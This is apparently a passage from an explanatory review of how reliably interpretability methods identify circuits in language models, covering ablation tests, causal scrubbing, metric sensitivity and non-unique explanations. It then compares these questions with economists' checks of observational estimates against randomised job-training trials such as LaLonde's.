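*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested necessity on a larger scale, with six tasks and five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Li and Subramani zero-ablated each task's circuit of attention heads and MLPs, then compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from ablating a random set of the same size and composition. Ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more on five of the six tasks, but there was little difference on the sixth, Boolean logic.

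They then tested each task with other tasks' circuits ablated. With one discovery method, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs, which many tasks need. Beating a random set is therefore a weak test, since a circuit can pass it by containing parts that the model uses for everything. Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but the circuit for a single example typically shared only about 4 percent of its neurons with the circuit for the whole task.

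*Query Circuits* (2025) reports a less strict test, related to the independence test, on multiple-choice questions. On two standard benchmarks, the circuits' complements scored about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 means full recovery of the model's performance, and random circuits scored about the same. This supports the view that the circuits carry most of what matters, but the test compares average performance, so it would miss the dependence across examples that Shi and colleagues looked for.

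### Causal scrubbing

Researchers can identify the right connections in a circuit and still be wrong about what those connections do. In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published *Causal Scrubbing*, a method for testing the whole explanation at once.

In causal scrubbing, the researcher first states which feature of the input each component represents. For example, she might claim that a component records only whether the first of three numbers is greater than 3. When the model reads (8, 0, 4), replacing that component's activation with its activation on (5, 6, 7) should then make no difference, because both first numbers are greater than 3. If her explanation leaves a component out, an activation from any input should work. Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output and makes all the replacements that the explanation permits, choosing the substitute inputs at random.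 If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

Redwood tried this on a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. One version of the explanation identified three heads that supply the answer and described how two of them work. It recovered 88 percent of the model's performance. A version that described only the third head recovered 84 percent, and one that described all three recovered 72 percent. A more specific explanation permits more replacements, so it has more chances to fail.

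These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. On Redwood's scale, 100 percent is the intact model's loss (its prediction error) and 0 is its loss when the correct answers are shuffled. The explanation that recovered 72 percent left a loss of 1.22. A model that gave the same probability for every string of parentheses would have had a lower loss, 0.57.

The second trial tested an explanation of induction in a two-layer model. In the usual account, an early head marks each token with the one before it. A later head, the induction head, uses these marks to find the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and copies it. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* breaks this account into three claims about what the induction heads read. Scrubbing everything except the stated source of the copied content recovered 90 percent of the heads' contribution. Testing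 the claim about what the heads search for recovered 51 percent, and testing the claim about what they match it against recovered 79 percent. Testing all three claims together recovered only 35 percent.

Three rounds of revision raised this figure to 62, 76 and then 91 percent, and a fourth, which made the claim more specific, lowered it to 86 percent. The revisions let the heads use the last three tokens instead of one and let information pass through several other heads in the first layer. The induction circuit that passed two of Shi and colleagues' tests came from an automated search in a similar model, so it may well include connections that the usual account omits.

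Alexandre Variengien, who helped find the indirect-object circuit, later tested it with causal scrubbing. The original test had recovered 87 percent of the logit difference. Scrubbing all heads outside the circuit, but not the MLPs, recovered 50 percent, and a stricter version that kept only direct interactions between heads inside the circuit recovered 22 percent. The standard deviations across sentences were 57 and 64 percentage points. Variengien concluded that the circuit is probably one of the best small descriptions available, but that many more paths matter than a short description can include.

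Passing would not have proved the explanation right. Redwood Research points out that an explanation can score too well if it leaves out components that oppose the right answer, such as negative name movers. The method also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data.

One of the method's developers later wrote that few people had adopted it, partly because it is awkward to implement and partly because it makes explanations look bad. Another researcher replied that it had worked reasonably well on toy models, including one that does modular arithmetic. If researchers avoid a test because explanations score poorly on it, the published scores will come disproportionately from more lenient tests.

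### How the score depends on the method

Variengien attributed part of the fall from 87 to 50 percent to resample ablation, which does more damage here than the original mean ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, varied such choices one by one. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. For the indirect-object circuit, the choice changed the score considerably:

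| Change in method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole components | Higher |
| Resample instead of mean ablation | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Use more sentences to compute the mean | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Higher |

Some combinations gave scores above 100 percent and others below 0. Ablating connections at the positions that Wang and colleagues specified matches their hypothesis best, and it gave a median well above 100 percent. A score above 100 percent means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the model does, not that the circuit is especially good.

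In the indirect-object circuit, removing the connections that the search never identified raised the score, perhaps because some of them work against the right answer. This is surprising because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that testing whole components, which keeps those connections, can inflate a circuit's score.

The order of averaging matters because some sentences have small logit differences. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the circuit recovers 100 percent of the model's average. But it recovers 75 percent on the first sentence and 200 percent on the second, and those percentages average 137.5. On real sentences, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the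 circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual sentences.

Even for a compiled model, the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. In the proportion model, one connection carries only the tokens' positions. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit must include the connection. The connection is unnecessary under resampling, which leaves the information intact because positions are the same in every input. Miller and colleagues found that three automated search methods scored perfectly on compiled models when judged against the resampling circuits, but appeared to make mistakes when judged against the zero-ablation ones.

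The problem persists in recent work. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that 79 heads retain about 60 percent of the model's margin for the right answer, and that no minimal set of heads emerged. An early version of the test used replacement values that mixed up two sets of labels. Such an error could raise or lower the result by up to one nat, which changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

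### Resampling the data

Changing the examples can change which circuit a search finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, drew 100 new datasets from the original examples, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks, which for two circuits of 100 connections each would mean about 72 shared connections. Paraphrasing the prompts gave a higher overlap of 0.80.

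Much of the variation begins with the measured effects of individual connections. When Méloux and colleagues computed these effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across examples was often about half the mean. With the fast approximations that most searches use, it was larger than the mean. The choice of method also mattered. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, some reasonable settings produced circuits whose overlap with the typical circuit was below 0.1.

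Many of these circuits reproduced the model poorly. In that Llama model, the indirect-object circuits had between 3 and 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of inputs. Bad circuits unsurprisingly differ from one another, and circuits that reproduced the model well might be more stable. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling exceeds 0.8. They also caution that instability may come from noise, so it doesn't prove that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well.

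In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran 15,840 combinations of published settings on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Fewer than half produced a circuit that met the required score. The median pair of passing circuits shared 4 percent of their connections. About 48 percent of the circuits lay mainly in early layers and 44 percent mainly in late ones, so two analysts could easily disagree about where the model does the task.

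Differences in size explain part of this. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a 10-connection circuit can overlap by at most 2 percent with a 500-connection one. But when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the most involved part of the model still differed in 27 percent of pairs, compared with 38 percent for random circuits.

### One circuit for several mechanisms

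Nearly all these searches average each connection's effect over a dataset before they select a circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) that averaging assumes the model handles every example the same way.

To test what happens when a dataset does not rely on a single mechanism, researchers mixed two tasks in equal parts. These were addition and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the addition circuit had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on entity binding, where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than an empty circuit. The entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit found from the mixed data scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the separate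 circuits did on their own tasks. It was mostly the two separate circuits put together, and only 2 percent of its connections belonged to neither. Its high faithfulness scores therefore did not reveal that it combined two mechanisms.

Circuits don't always transfer, even between variants of one task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three people in the sentence instead of two, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant also worked on another. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. These totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. For indirect object identification, circuits transferred both ways for 3 of 21 pairs, none of them in GPT-2 small. For continuing a repeated sequence, they transferred both ways for all nine pairs, so changing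 the wording doesn't always change the mechanism.

One-way transfer is ambiguous because the circuit for a harder variant may include everything the easier variant needs. The 7 pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms.

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the examples before searching for circuits. Their method records which connections matter for each example, groups examples with similar records and finds a circuit for each group. It largely separated the two variants in all 7 of the clearest pairs, and in 4 of those the resulting circuits each worked on a different variant. For the other 129 pairs, the groups did not consistently separate the variants more clearly than a random split did. The researchers also had to specify the number of groups within a task, which somebody studying an unfamiliar behaviour would not know.

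## Can different sets of components explain the same behaviour?

Different sets of components can explain the same behaviour because a set can be sufficient for the behaviour without mediating the whole effect. Suppose three heads each add 1 to the logit difference on the clean sentence and −1 on the corrupted one, so that the total is 3 or −3. Zeroing two of the heads on the clean sentence leaves a difference of 1, and the model still prefers "Mary". Each head alone is therefore a circuit that always gives the right answer, and the three circuits share no heads. But replacing one head's clean output with its corrupted value lowers the difference only from 3 to 1. That drop of 2 is a third of the total effect of 6, so none of the three heads is a complete mediator. No head changes its output when another is removed, so self-repair does not explain the result.

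### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could test every possible explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every way of deleting neurons and connections, and 85 of the resulting circuits still computed XOR without error.

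They then interpreted each circuit by matching its neurons to logic gates. XOR can be built in more than one way. For example, "A or B, but not both" uses different intermediate steps from "A without B, or B without A". A single neuron can also match more than one gate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are on. With a cut-off between 0 and 1 it is an OR gate, and with a cut-off between 1 and 2 it is an AND gate. The 85 circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

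Interventions did not identify a single explanation either. Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that might carry its intermediate steps. They copied activations from one input to another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms on the XOR network, but 159 assignments of steps to neurons passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

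These totals overstate the variety of explanations, since two circuits that differ by one connection count separately. Still, as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Networks that had to learn several gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates. Language models learn many tasks, so they might have fewer explanations than these toy networks. But in a larger test, on a network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The earlier layers were too large to search.

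Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a network. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. This reasoning is harder to apply to a claim of complete mediation, because if one circuit carries the whole effect of the input, a separate circuit can't carry part of it.

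### Two circuits with 96 connections in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival circuits in pretrained models, mainly GPT-2 small. Their search learns a score for each connection that determines whether to keep it, and it minimises

loss = task error + sparsity penalty + completeness penalty + overlap penalty

The sparsity penalty favours small circuits, and the completeness penalty favours circuits whose removal destroys the behaviour. The overlap penalty, which is new, applies once the search has found one circuit and increases with each connection that the next circuit reuses.

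For the indirect-object task, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4 percent of the model. With every other connection zeroed, each circuit ranked the right name higher on every test sentence. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1 percent of the distinct connections across both. Across nine tasks, the overlap ranged from 4.1 to 11.0 percent, and accuracy was always above 91 percent.

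Chen and colleagues describe this small overlap as close to chance, but the circuits share about twice as many connections as the roughly 46 expected from two random sets of those sizes. The overlap is much larger for whole components: the two circuits have 64 percent of their heads and MLPs in common, and the figure ranges from 49 to 93 percent across the tasks. However, each indirect-object circuit includes about 70 percent of all the components, so substantial overlap would be expected by chance. A researcher who takes a set of heads as the mediator would find the two circuits fairly similar, while one who takes a set of connections would find them almost unrelated.

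Without the overlap penalty, circuits found by two searches from different random starting points shared 18.5 percent of their connections on this task and up to 26.4 percent on others. Over 20 such searches, 6,560 connections appeared in at least one indirect-object circuit, but only 20 appeared in all of them.

These figures depend heavily on the criterion of success. Chen and colleagues ran a different search method with two objectives. When a circuit only had to get the right name, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4 percent of their connections. When it had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the least similar pair shared 34 percent. The researchers suspect that the stricter objective makes circuits look more stable than they are, because it keeps connections unrelated to the task. But the result also fits the example of the three heads, because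 far more circuits can put "Mary" ahead of "John" than can reproduce how far ahead the model puts it.

### A circuit of three connections

Chen and colleagues intersected many of their circuits and pruned the result to a circuit with only three connections. These run from the input to the first MLP, from there to head L10H7, and from that head to the logits. On its own, this circuit scores the right name above the wrong one on 86.7 percent of sentences.

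L10H7 is a negative name mover, so in the intact model it lowers the logit of the correct name. The small circuit probably succeeds by a shortcut. It supplies the content that the head copies but cuts off the inputs that control where the head attends, so the head presumably attends to all positions about equally. The head would then lower the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once. If so, the circuit is nearly sufficient for the task but doesn't show how the full model does it.

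Deleting any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, while deleting any two lowered it to about 31 percent. Guessing between the names would give 50 percent, so zeroing two connections pushes the model towards the wrong name as well as removing information.

The search could not find an accurate circuit for the whole task without these three connections. It did find sparse, accurate circuits without them when it was run only on sentences with the names in one order. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that no component is indispensable, which is too strong, because when the order is fixed, the right answer is always the first name mentioned or always the second, and a circuit can succeed without detecting which name occurs twice.

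### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove that faithful circuits with little overlap exist, but the proof assumes most of this conclusion. It leaves out normalisation layers and treats the connections' effects on the logits as approximately additive. It also assumes that the logit of the full model's answer exceeds every alternative's by at least γ on every prompt, and that each circuit's logits stay within δ of the full model's, where δ < γ/2. These two assumptions guarantee that both circuits give the full model's answer, because the leading logit can fall by at most δ and another can rise by at most δ, which is not enough to change the answer. The theorem also assumes that two sets of connections with little overlap make matching contributions to the logits.

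A counting argument is meant to support that last assumption, but it is much weaker evidence than the experiments. It holds that there are so many possible circuits that some must produce nearly the same outputs. However, the number of distinguishable outputs grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The proof counts one removable connection for each head and MLP, or 156 in a model shaped like GPT-2 small, which gives at most about 2¹⁵² circuits of any one size. If each prompt had only two distinguishable outcomes, 152 prompts would be enough to match that number, and the argument would no longer guarantee that two circuits produce nearly the same outputs. Even if two circuits did match, both could disagree with the model.

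### One mechanism or several?

Chen and colleagues' own figures give a reason to doubt their view that the circuits are distinct mechanisms, all active when the model runs normally. When they removed the first indirect-object circuit, the remaining network's accuracy was 46 percent, about chance, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. An independent second mechanism should have kept working. Either the second circuit depends on some of the 96 shared connections, or it works only when the rest of the network is removed. Removing the three-connection circuit's connections from the circuits found earlier cut their average accuracy to 52 percent, which suggests that shared connections matter.

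*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports the opposite reading, that a search can return many different circuits for the same computation. The researchers used a copying task, in which the model continues a repeated sequence. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control, and extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models.

The 75 circuits differed a good deal. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5 percent of their connections on average, compared with 36.6 percent for two circuits from different bands. This small gap was statistically reliable, and circuits from the same band were slightly more alike in every model. A researcher who compared only structure might conclude that the model handles rare and common words differently.

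A transfer test suggested the opposite. The researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added connections improved accuracy on the other conditions 81 to 97 percent as much as on the condition they came from. In all but the smallest model, the connections found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

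The researchers also copied the residual stream at the last position from a run on one band into a run on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied run at least 94 percent of the time. This result adds little because the layers concerned were the last or nearly the last, where the stream at that position determines the next token almost by design.

A control experiment is more useful because it shows that the transfer test can detect separate mechanisms. The researchers trained small transformers on two rules, with the first token of the prompt determining whether to copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In six models, ablating attention heads disrupted only the copying, and ablating MLPs disrupted only the recall. Circuits for the same rule shared 79 percent of their connections, compared with 21 percent for circuits for different rules.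 This time, connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

Component overlap alone is a poor guide to whether two circuits use the same mechanism. Li and Subramani found that circuits of attention heads and MLPs identified by two methods for the same task shared only 23 percent of their components, while circuits identified by one method for two different tasks shared 56 percent. Rai and colleagues compared pairs of circuits for different variants of a task. The median overlap was 54 percent when each circuit worked on the other's variant and 55 percent when only one did.

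Some differences between circuits are real, however. Rai and colleagues studied the task of naming a box's contents and found a circuit in Qwen2.5-7B for questions about the first object listed. Its faithfulness was 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object. Performance declined as the positions moved further apart. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied how common the tokens were, which doesn't change what the model has to do, so its result may not extend to changes such as object position.

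Transfer tests can show that a model doesn't use separate circuits for rare and common words, but not whether it runs two redundant routes on every input, because circuits for both routes would transfer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* acknowledges this, and its evidence directly supports only two sources of variation: unstable search results, and the ability of several minimal circuits to reproduce the same computation.

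To find out whether a model also contains independent routes, researchers would have to remove the circuits from the full model one at a time and then together. If the routes are independent, the model should still do the task after losing either circuit and fail only after losing both. If the circuits are two samples of one mechanism, removing either should make the model fail. GPT-2 small failed after the first circuit was removed, which fits a shared mechanism better. This isn't conclusive, because zeroing over a thousand connections could also have disrupted an otherwise intact second route.

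### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

The same question arises when researchers alter a group of neurons and the model's answer changes. The interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which then answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Removing 18 random neurons had almost no effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary. The experiments used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

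In the simpler task, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Yavuz selected 12 neurons whose removal did the most harm. Setting them to zero cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. The neurons' separate effects added up almost exactly to their combined effect. Zeroing the same group also cut the margin by 24 percent on ten new questions. These results meet the usual standards for a successful demonstration.

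Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin barely changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them had removed a constant that later layers depend on, not information about the country. A mediator has to change when the input changes. In the linear example, where M = aX + e₂, the coefficient a is close to zero for these neurons, so they mediate almost none of the difference between questions, however large their effect on the answer.

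The other task used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to get from the film to Simba, then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote their activations at the last token with those from a run on the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" An answer counted as flipped if the model now preferred the intermediate name, here "Simba".

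| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by two disjoint subsets | Smallest subset that flips an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 of 10 | 1 to 6 neurons |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 to 8 neurons |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 of 8 | 1 to 7 neurons |

Random neurons never flipped an answer. The full group was rarely necessary. In 17 of the 28 cases where the answer flipped, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it.

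These neurons do respond to the question. The same group had a similar effect on rephrasings and much less effect on other questions, even with activations from those questions' own first steps. But part of the effect is disruption. Activations from a two-step question unrelated to Simba typically removed 85 to 92 percent of the margin.

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with an original margin below 4 logits, and for 4 of the 13 with larger margins. Yavuz calls this result exploratory because the cut-off of 4 was chosen after looking at the Qwen results, and because the questions with small margins may differ in other ways.

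Arithmetic alone would produce a link between the margin and the existence of disjoint subsets. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 and their effects add. If the margin is 2, any five neurons flip the answer, and the 12 neurons can form two separate groups of five. If the margin is 4, a flip takes nine neurons, so any two groups that flip the answer must share at least six, even though each neuron has the same effect as before. In the real models the effects were roughly additive, so the existence of disjoint subsets may be better evidence of how close the model was to changing its answer than of how many mechanisms it has.

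The samples are small, at most 11 questions per model, and no model has more than 1.7 billion parameters. Yavuz also identified the disjoint subsets from the logits, without checking what text the model would generate. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, generated text confirmed four subsets of four neurons, but all four included the same two neurons, so they were not disjoint. The search covered only 12 chosen neurons, so it can show that alternatives exist but can't rule them out elsewhere in the network.

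### Features that depend on the dictionary

So far the components have been fixed parts of a network, and explanations have differed only in which parts they included. With sparse autoencoders, the components are learned features, and they depend on how many features the researcher chooses before training. The set of features an autoencoder learns is called its dictionary.

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's true features, each complete and indivisible. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing dictionaries of different sizes, mostly trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 (43 percent) had no close match in a dictionary of 768 features. Two features counted as a close match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, where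 1 means they point in the same direction.

The cut-off is a rule of thumb based on an experiment in which the researchers added features from the larger dictionary to the smaller one, one at a time. Features with a similarity below 0.7 tended to make the approximation more accurate, so they supplied something the smaller dictionary lacked, while those above 0.7 tended to make it worse because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. One of the missing features, which responds to the phrase "make sure", has a similarity of only about 0.3 to its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary.

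Larger dictionaries also combine features that smaller ones keep separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six features, so a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Training favours the combinations because fewer features are active at a time, even though the combinations add no information.

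Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second sparse autoencoder on the features of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. It broke each feature into about four simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, became a combination that included science, famous people and Germany. A language model shown only the descriptions of the parts picked the original feature from five options 73 percent of the time. The parts account for only 55 percent of the variation among the original features.

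The feature that appears to mediate an effect therefore depends on the dictionary. In the coloured shapes example, the small dictionary has one feature that could mediate the effect of blueness, while the large one splits that effect among features for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles. Ablating the "blue square" feature would remove only part of the effect of blueness, along with some of the effect of squareness.

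The features missing from the smaller dictionary cause a different problem. Part of what the "make sure" feature represents remains in that dictionary's reconstruction error, so any effect this part has on the output bypasses the smaller dictionary's features but not the larger one's. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is sensible for a practical tool, but a claim of complete mediation should hold when the dictionary changes, or at least be limited to a named dictionary.

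## What did economists learn by checking such assumptions against experiments?

Economists learned that an estimate can match an experiment's result even when its assumptions look false, and that the match rarely carries over to other data. This evidence comes from within-study comparisons, which use the result of a randomised trial as a benchmark. A researcher replaces the trial's control group with people who never took part, adjusts for the differences between the groups, and checks whether the new estimate is close to the benchmark.

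Most of these comparisons test an assumption about the treatment rather than about a mediator. The assumption, called unconfoundedness, is that who gets the treatment is as good as random among people with the same recorded background. It rules out hidden common causes of treatment and outcome, much as assuming an unconfounded mediator rules out hidden common causes of mediator and outcome.

### LaLonde's test

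Robert LaLonde published the best-known comparison in 1986, and *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2025) reviews and updates it. LaLonde studied the National Supported Work programme, which gave Americans with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training and then help in finding work. Among the men in his sample, 297 were randomly assigned to the programme and 425 to the control group. In 1978, the trainees earned an average of $886 more than the controls.

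He then replaced the controls with men from two national surveys, nearly 16,000 from the Current Population Survey (CPS) and 2,490 from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID). The CPS men had earned about $14,000 in 1975 and the PSID men about $19,000, compared with $3,000 for the men in the trial. LaLonde therefore also tried smaller groups, leaving out men who had jobs or differed from the trainees in other ways. The table gives some of his estimates of the programme's effect, in dollars.

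| Men compared with the trainees | No adjustment | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Growth in earnings since 1975 | All recorded variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial controls | 886 | 798 | 847 | 662 |
| PSID, full group | −15,578 | −8,067 | 425 | −1,228 |
| CPS, full group | −8,870 | −4,416 | 1,714 | −805 |
| CPS, narrowest group | −1,300 | 224 | −1,637 | 1,466 |

The growth column uses difference-in-differences. The trainees earned $10,585 less than the full CPS group in 1975 and $8,870 less in 1978, and the method counts the whole reduction of about $1,700 as the effect of training. It assumes that the gap would otherwise have stayed the same. That is doubtful for training programmes, because people often join after an unusually bad year and would have recovered some of their earnings anyway.

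With the trial controls, LaLonde's seven regression methods put the effect of training on earnings between $662 and $897. With the six survey groups as controls instead, the same methods gave 42 estimates, 30 of them negative. An evaluator without the trial could easily have concluded that training lowered earnings. Tests of how well each model fitted the data were little help in choosing among them.

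LaLonde also estimated the training's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before the training took place. Economists now call this a placebo test, because the treatment can't have affected the outcome. After adjustment for age, schooling and race, the estimate was −$21 with the trial controls and −$7,624 with the full PSID group, a clear sign that the PSID group was a poor comparison. But a group can pass a crude placebo test and still give a biased estimate. The narrowest CPS group's 1975 earnings differed from the trainees' by only $337, about one standard error, yet its unadjusted estimate for 1978 was more than $2,000 too low.

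### The dispute over matching

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached the opposite conclusion with LaLonde's data, which they had recovered from old tapes. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, 185 trainees and 260 controls. The benchmark for this subset was $1,794, perhaps because the subset included more long-term unemployed men. The benchmark was also imprecise. *A Python Library for Empirical Calibration* (Wang, Miao and Sun, 2019) reports a 95 percent confidence interval from $479 to $3,110.

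Dehejia and Wahba estimated each man's propensity score, the probability that a man with his recorded background was a trainee. They dropped survey men whose scores were below the lowest trainee score and compared the rest with trainees who had similar scores. The results were close to the benchmark, and changing the survey or the model for the scores made little difference. Other methods also work on this subset. Wang and colleagues weighted the CPS men to match the trainees on 52 variables and obtained estimates of $1,571 or $1,713, depending on how they penalised uneven weights.

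Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd replied that the success depended on the choice of subset. On LaLonde's original male sample, similar methods mostly gave negative estimates. They also argued for looking at growth in earnings, which removes the influence of traits that raise or lower a man's earnings by the same amount every year. Bach, Klaassen and colleagues (2025) take up this argument in *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* and ask how much bias would remain if other hidden traits affected the growth itself.

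Dehejia and Wahba's subset is still a valid experiment, since they selected it using only information from before the training. But it contains 62 percent of LaLonde's male trainees, and researchers can't rely on a method that works only for this subset when they evaluate other programmes.

### The right average with the wrong assumptions

Imbens and Xu reanalysed the subset with ten estimators, including recent machine-learning methods. They first checked overlap, a form of positivity that requires every trainee to have counterparts in the survey with a similar background. Many trainees had none, so they trimmed the samples by dropping people without counterparts and matching each remaining trainee to one man from the survey.

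Trimming the comparison group from about 16,000 men to 185 raises the standard error of a difference in means by only about 40 percent (Imbens and Xu say 30). This is because the variance is proportional to 1/185 + 1/n, where n is the number of comparison men.

Trimming the samples to improve overlap made the estimators give similar results, but those results did not always match the trial's. With the CPS men, all the estimates were positive before trimming, and several were near the $1,794 benchmark. After trimming, they clustered around $1,911, the benchmark for the trimmed sample. With the PSID men, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420 before trimming and were all negative afterwards. The trial gave $306 for comparable men, although the standard errors were too large to rule out chance as the reason for the difference.

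A placebo test casts doubt on unconfoundedness in the CPS data, even though the main results appear to support it. Imbens and Xu estimated the "effect" of training on 1975 earnings, adjusting for 1974 earnings and the other background variables. The estimate was close to zero when they used the trial's control group. When they used men from the survey instead, every estimator gave a large negative effect, even after trimming.

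The placebo test could have failed because it has to leave out 1975 earnings, which the main analysis controls for, so the failure doesn't prove that the main estimate is biased. But the estimated effects for different kinds of trainee also cast doubt on the CPS results. In the trial, these effects ranged from −$236 to $3,817. With the full CPS group, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, and over a quarter were negative. The average was right because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. After trimming, the two sets of effects roughly agreed, though the CPS effects were still more spread out.

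The results for women were similar. Many modern methods produced estimates close to the trial's when they used women from the PSID, but those estimates were imprecise. A placebo test on the number of children the women had in 1975 also failed.

Imbens and Xu contrast these cases with a study of how the size of a lottery prize affected the later earnings of players in Massachusetts. Bigger winners may have bought more tickets, so prizes were not random in the sample. But the researchers had six years of earlier earnings for each player, and the placebo tests supported unconfoundedness. No trial confirmed the estimate, but the case for believing it is stronger than the case for the CPS estimate, which did match a trial result.

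### How often do estimates match trials?

Early reviewers of job-training comparisons judged that the adjusted estimates differed from the trial's in every comparison except Dehejia and Wahba's. The errors roughly canceled when reviewers averaged over many studies, but that is little help to someone who has only one study.

Such counts depend on the definition of a match. Steven Glazerman, Dan Levy and David Myers, who combined twelve job-training comparisons in 2003, suggested treating estimates of annual earnings as similar if they differ by no more than $1,000. By this standard, 12 of LaLonde's 42 survey-based estimates for men match the $886 benchmark, and they are the only positive ones. But an estimate of zero would also match, although it would imply that the programme did not raise earnings.

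Under another definition, two estimates agree if both are statistically significant or both are not. Even perfect replications often fail this test. If each of two identical studies has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, they agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

A third option is to test whether the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain. This favours small studies, which can rarely rule out chance. In a Kentucky job-training study, the trial gave an effect on annual earnings of about $1,350, while four other estimates ranged from about $715 to $1,350. The differences were rarely significant, so the study counts as a success. In a Tennessee study of small school classes, the trial showed a gain of 12.7 percentile points and the adjusted comparison a gain of 17.8. That difference was significant, so the study counts as a failure, even though both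 estimates favour small classes and the difference is proportionally smaller than the largest one in Kentucky.

Twelve comparisons published in the decade to 2008, only two of them about job training, gave better results. Eight came reasonably close to the trial's result, two did so in some analyses but not in others, and two disagreed with it. In every successful comparison, the researchers either knew how people had come to receive the treatment or had chosen a comparison group that was similar from the start.

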